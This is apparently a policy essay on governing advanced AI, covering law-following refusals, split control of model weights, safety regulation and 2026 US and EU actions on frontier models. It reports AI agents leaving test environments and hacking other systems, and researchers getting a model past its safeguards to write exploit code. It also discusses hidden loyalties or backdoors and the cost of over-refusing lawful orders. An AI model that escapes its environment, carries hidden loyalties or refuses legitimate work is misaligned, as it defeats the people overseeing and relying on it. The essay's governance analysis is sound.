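If AI replaces soldiers and officials, developers could train it to refuse some orders in an attempt to preserve the check those people provide. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025), warning of "AI henchmen" that would break the law for the people they serve. Davidson and colleagues also want developers and governments to agree on rules against AI helping with coups and to build those rules into the systems.

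American soldiers must obey lawful orders but can't excuse an obvious crime by saying that someone ordered it. An AI system could follow the same standard, carrying out orders whose legality is debatable but refusing to shoot peaceful protesters or delete votes. The narrow standard matters because clearly unlawful orders are probably rare. Suppose an AI system receives 100,000 orders, of which 10 are clearly unlawful. If it refuses nine of those but also 1 percent of the lawful orders, it will wrongly refuse about 1,000 orders, and commanders would soon want to remove the safeguard. If it wrongly refused only one lawful order in 10,000, it would make about 10 such mistakes, which commanders might accept.

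The system would also need a way to determine what the law is. Executive branch lawyers usually advise the president on what is legal, and a president could choose lawyers who approve almost anything. The system could instead follow published court decisions, but courts may not have ruled on a new kind of order. When an order's legality is in doubt, the system could delay it briefly and alert a legal officer outside the normal chain of command.

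Whoever holds a model's weights could remove this safeguard. A government project would have the weights of its own model, so its engineers could retrain it to obey orders it would otherwise refuse, just as people strip safeguards from openly released models. A few engineers might be enough, and AI systems could eventually do the work instead. The safeguard would be harder to remove if the law required several offices to approve every change to the model and if outside auditors regularly tested the version in use.

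Under NSPM-11, a supplier that trained its model to refuse unlawful orders might seem to have kept the power to prevent the military from using the model, so the supplier would need the government's approval. But Trump also told agencies to prioritize research on steerable and controllable AI that meets mission requirements, "including constitutional protections". That could justify the government itself in asking for AI that follows the law, though the order doesn't mention refusals.

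Aguirre points out that an extremely capable AI system will either obey some group of people completely or sometimes act against their instructions, in which case they don't fully control it. Building in a safeguard against human abuse therefore means giving up some control over the AI. A narrow list of forbidden acts limits that loss, because the system would never have to decide for itself what was good for the country. But developers would still have to make it refuse to help with a coup without also making it resist a legitimate shutdown.

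### Access for other institutions

Congress and the courts could also use the project's best systems themselves, as Davidson and colleagues recommend in calling for wide access to AI capabilities. Congressional staff could then search spending records for a hidden program, and judges could test the government's technical claims. If the executive branch supplied the models, though, it could give Congress a weaker version or one with a hidden loyalty.

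Senate staff investigating the CIA's interrogation program had to read the agency's documents on computers that the CIA provided. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly accessed the staff's files, and the agency's director apologized. A legislature that wants to check an AI project should therefore run its own copy of the model on its own computers. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights, could show whether that copy is identical to the one the agencies use. The fingerprints would still match if both copies contained the same backdoor, so Congress would also need independent experts to examine the model.

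The president could end this access by classifying the newest model or delaying updates. Congress could respond by refusing to fund the project, as long as most of its members put the institution ahead of their party.

### More than one key

A state could also split control over a single system. Engineers can encrypt a model's weights and divide the key among five offices so that any three together can unlock them. The computers running the model would have to prevent anyone from copying the unlocked weights elsewhere, because the copy would work without the key.

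Splitting control among five keyholders protects little if one person appoints them all and can dismiss them. Two officers must act together to launch an American nuclear missile, for example, but the president can order the launch alone. Congress probably couldn't keep a key for itself, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress can't give executive power to an official it can remove. Federal judges are a better choice because they serve for life. They already approve wiretaps and some intelligence surveillance, though the special court that reviews surveillance requests has approved the great majority of them.

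The state could also split control by using models from several developers, so that a plotter would have to corrupt all of them. Each model could check the others' work for signs of a hidden loyalty. In NSPM-11, Trump criticizes earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and tells agencies to buy advanced models from several companies. He was worried about suppliers that might refuse to cooperate, but the same policy makes it harder for anyone to take over the military's AI through a single model. A national project that absorbed all the developers would leave the armed forces with one supplier again.

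## Can a government impose safety measures on all developers without running the systems itself?

A government that wants to keep several AI developers can require all of them to take the same precautions. Similarly, American airlines compete on fares and routes, but none can save money by flying a type of aircraft that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hasn't certified.

### Absorbing a cost or equalizing it

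A state can pay for a safeguard itself or require every developer to pay for it. Suppose two developers each have $20 billion in yearly sales, and the safeguard costs each of them 2 percent of sales, or $400 million a year. A developer that adopts it alone must accept a lower profit or charge more than its rival. If the government pays for both, taxpayers spend $800 million a year. If a law requires both developers to use the safeguard, taxpayers pay only for the inspectors, and both developers can raise prices by about 2 percent without losing customers to each other.

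In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, even a modest legal minimum for safety helps. Suppose the leading American developer is 0.1 ahead of its closest domestic rival and the enmity between them is 0.5. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If a law forbids anyone in the country to go below 0.2, the leader already complies, but its rival can no longer threaten to go lower. The leader can therefore raise its own level to 0.3 and stay in front.

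The law doesn't bind foreign developers. Suppose one of them is 0.3 behind the American leader and has an enmity of 1. It will stay behind as long as the leader's safety level is no higher than 0.3, the gap divided by the enmity. If American law required a safety level of 0.5, the foreign developer could overtake with a level just under 0.2. The chance of disaster would then be about 80 percent, the same as with no law. A domestic law can let developers use the country's lead to improve safety, but it can't safely require more than that lead allows.

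A rule that applies equally to all developers still burdens small ones most if complying has a fixed cost. Belfield would avoid this by regulating only training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power, which few companies can afford. He would also let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they followed the rules.

### Rules, subsidies and permission to cooperate

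A subsidy can pay for researchers, computing power and secure buildings, but it can't make up for the time a company loses to safety work. If the government pays for three months of extra tests, the company still releases its model three months after a rival that skipped them. A rule can impose the same three-month delay on every developer. Subsidies are better suited to research that every developer can reuse, such as the work that Britain's Alignment Project funds.

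*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a government approval process for AI models, modeled on how the FAA certifies aircraft. A developer would need the regulator's permission before starting a very large training run. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to test each one. The developer could release the model only after the model passed, and would still have to meet some safety conditions afterward. The regulator would be involved before training because a dangerous model could be stolen, or used inside the company, long before any release.

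The FAA's record is good but not perfect. When *Certified Safe* appeared, American commercial aviation had had only two deaths since 2010, though a collision near Washington killed 67 people a few months later. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, which crashed twice abroad in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would probably depend on developers even more. It would also need a complete list of what to check, which SUBSAFE had and frontier AI lacks.

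Deadlines for regulators can also weaken a rule. In 1937, a liquid medicine containing a poison used as antifreeze killed more than 100 Americans. Congress then required drug companies to submit evidence of safety, but it gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to block an unsafe drug. Congress extended the limit to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly in other countries.

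Companies could also agree among themselves to slow down, if the law let them. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, even if their motive is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that low bids would endanger the public.

Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could hold safety talks, while Sam Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

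Public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, because executives can favor a slowdown without promising each other anything. But the suit may discourage cooperation even if it fails, since company lawyers will advise against any meeting that a plaintiff could call a conspiracy. The subscribers also have some reason to worry, because if four companies agreed to release new models half as often, they could spend less on training and keep prices high, whether or not the models became safer.

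In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies that want to share test results or warn each other about a dangerous ability. An agreement to delay releases would need stronger protection. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies, and those that follow it have a defense against antitrust suits. The government used this power during the pandemic to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment.

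| Policy | Who pays | What happens to a careful company's disadvantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for all developers | Companies and their customers | Disappears among domestic developers | The regulator must know what to require |
| Subsidy | Taxpayers | Shrinks in money but not in time | Companies may take money for work they would have done anyway |
| Permission to coordinate | Companies and their customers | Disappears only among those that agree | A company can refuse to join, or use safety as an excuse to limit competition |

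### An order that disclaimed licensing

President Trump chose a voluntary system in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which he signed on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones are "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

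The classified test covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking might escape review even if it could help design a virus or deceived its makers. Trump also included a clause saying that the order doesn't authorize mandatory licensing of new models. J. Benton Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) criticizes the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

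A voluntary review puts the same burden on all developers only if they all join. Otherwise, a company that waits 30 days can lose customers to one that doesn't, unless the government can punish refusal.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Ten days later, on June 12, the government used a much stronger power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, which had released Fable 5 three days earlier, that no foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without an export license. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer.

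Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Lutnick's general reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic said he acted after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable 5 to find several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

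In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, mentions two other explanations that circulated: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. Froman thinks the true cause may never be known.

Anthropic got its models back after about two and a half weeks of negotiations. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On June 26 Lutnick let a group of approved US organizations use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return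 of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

There is little public evidence of a safety gain. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own weaker Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. The new classifier therefore blocked help that attackers could easily get elsewhere, and it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but officials gave no public evidence against it. An undisclosed risk may still have justified the order.

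The order cost Anthropic about 18 days of sales of its best public model, and its customers had to use weaker ones. Rival models with the same reported weakness stayed on sale, so the order put Anthropic at a disadvantage to its competitors. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It still wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

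The order's legal basis was also disputed. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it an "unprecedented use of export control laws" because it restricted mere use of a model. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked whether the department had followed the interagency review and public notice that the law requires for newly controlled technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that the type of letter Lutnick had sent didn't need one (S&P Global, 2026).

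### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

In late June two White House offices requested, but did not order, that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that on June 26 OpenAI released the model to around 20 government-approved companies, a much stricter limit than OpenAI had expected. OpenAI complied, but objected in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

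The administration approved a broad launch on July 8. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the twelve-day wait equals about half a point of progress (14 × 12/365). OpenAI lost mainly sales, since the limits applied to customers. The users who had to wait included people who defend computer networks. Neither Axios nor OpenAI mentions officials finding a fault during the extra testing, so the safety gain is unknown.

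With both leading companies under restrictions, the burden was more equal than it had been two weeks earlier, but also less voluntary. A congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, and Kessler answered that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* come from opposite sides of American politics, but both describe the result as de facto licensing.

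### A rulebook that companies had to remember

On August 4 the White House showed selected companies the framework the executive order called for. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly, according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. These limits could slow work on the next model, as could those Anthropic set for its own staff in November.

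Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported in September that the White House had decided not to publish its AI framework and hadn't let the companies photograph it, so they were relying largely on memory. The version the companies saw had no process for publicly reporting accidents with unreleased models, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

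Companies outside the meeting knew even less. Some in the industry feared that these companies wouldn't volunteer for a review they didn't understand, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, had already called the approval system "opaque, almost vibes-based" (quoted in PYMNTS).

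Officials have good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, because a developer could train its model to pass a published test. But they don't need to hide which developers the review covers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers can tell whether the review applies to them.

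In October, basic questions about the framework were still open. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System*, published by the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who can read it, and whether a developer may share a model with foreign governments. In his Center for American Progress article, he warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. He wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge.

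Foreign rivals remain outside the system because the framework excludes open models and Chinese developers have no reason to volunteer for an American review. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for the Chinese models Kimi K3 or Qwen. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American releases could help Chinese companies sell competing models. Froman adds that foreign customers must now choose between American models that Washington could cut off at any time and weaker alternatives, largely from China. A 30-day review uses up little of a lead of several months, but suddenly losing access to a model could drive customers away for much longer.

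### A request to stop research

In early December the government tried to slow research as well as releases. The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to a New York Times report that Digg relayed in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, and they say these pose no immediate threat to the public.

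The two companies replied on December 5 in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they didn't announce a pause.

A pause would have delayed the companies' research and given the NSA influence over who could continue the work. The agency has a conflict of interest because it both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so it may want some weaknesses to stay secret. A request to two developers also doesn't cover a third that finds the same weakness. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that discoveries won't necessarily stay inside one country or a few labs. She favors careful disclosure over slower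 research, which would also slow the people trying to replace weak codes.

### Published rules in Europe

The European Union relies on a published law, the AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

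| | United States, 2026 | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order, with export controls as a threat | AI Act |
| Rules | Unpublished framework | Public |
| Before release | Up to 30 days of government review, voluntary in name | No general requirement for approval |
| Serious incidents | No public reporting process | Providers of the most powerful models must report to regulators |
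| Penalty | Loss of foreign users, or of all users in practice | Fines and limits on market access |

The EU's rules apply to every company that offers a model in Europe, including Chinese ones, so they equalize costs among more rivals than a purely American rule would. Developers and their customers pay for compliance. The Commission gains control over what developers can sell in Europe, and developers can challenge its fines in court.

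The fines may be too small to make developers adopt an expensive safeguard. A developer with $20 billion in turnover faces a fine of at most 3 percent, or $600 million. If the safeguard costs $400 million a year, avoiding a yearly fine justifies the expense only if the chance of the maximum fine is above two-thirds. If the safeguard costs more than 3 percent of turnover, no fine is large enough. Exclusion from the market is a stronger threat, because the same developer would lose $4 billion a year in sales if it earned a fifth of its turnover in Europe.

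The Commission has barely begun to use these powers. It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to Reuters' account of a Bloomberg report, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the EU can equalize the cost of safeguards on released models but not the cost of careful testing before release.

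### Sharing the cost and the control

Several proposals would give governments or the public more control than regulation does, without a full state takeover. Belfield suggests a partnership in which companies, the United States and its allies would train frontier models together at secure sites. It would begin with a pilot project, expand if that went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. He expects the partnership to be safer and less prone to misuse than a project run by one country or by large technology companies.

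Companies and taxpayers in several countries would share the cost of safety in Belfield's partnership. The United States would have the most control, but its allies could object to an abuse, or at least find out about it, a check that a purely national project lacks. The allies would probably want strong guarantees, since Lutnick's order in June 2026 cut off British and Japanese users along with Chinese ones. Once the partnership had absorbed the other projects, it would also have many of the dangers of a merger.

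In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the race model, proposes keeping development in private companies but opening their shares to investors and governments around the world. Shareholders would get votes and a share of the gains, but the host government would keep the final say because it would write and enforce the rules. Shareholders would pay for safety through lower profits, and customers might pay through higher prices.

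Wide ownership could reduce racing by lowering enmity. If Chinese investors owned part of the leading American developer, China would lose less by coming second. In the race model, if the leader is 0.2 ahead of its foreign rival, cutting China's enmity from 1 to 0.5 would let the leader raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.4. But dividends don't protect a country from a rival's army, and foreign owners would have to trust the host government not to take their shares. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. Investors who want quick returns might also oppose a long safety delay.

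Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50 percent public stake in large AI companies would split the safety cost more simply. If a delay cost a company $1 billion in profit, the public and the private shareholders would each lose $500 million. A government that also valued protecting the public from accidents might still vote for the delay. But it might not win, because half the shares isn't a majority, and the outcome would depend on who chose the directors.

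If the government held a stake in every leading developer, it would gain little when one overtook another, so it would have less reason to let them race. But it would also depend on their profits, so it would need a separate safety regulator. Norway, which owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, has a separate agency that oversees offshore safety. In the United States, the president's appointees would probably vote the public's shares, giving the White House a second way to control companies whose models it can already restrict.
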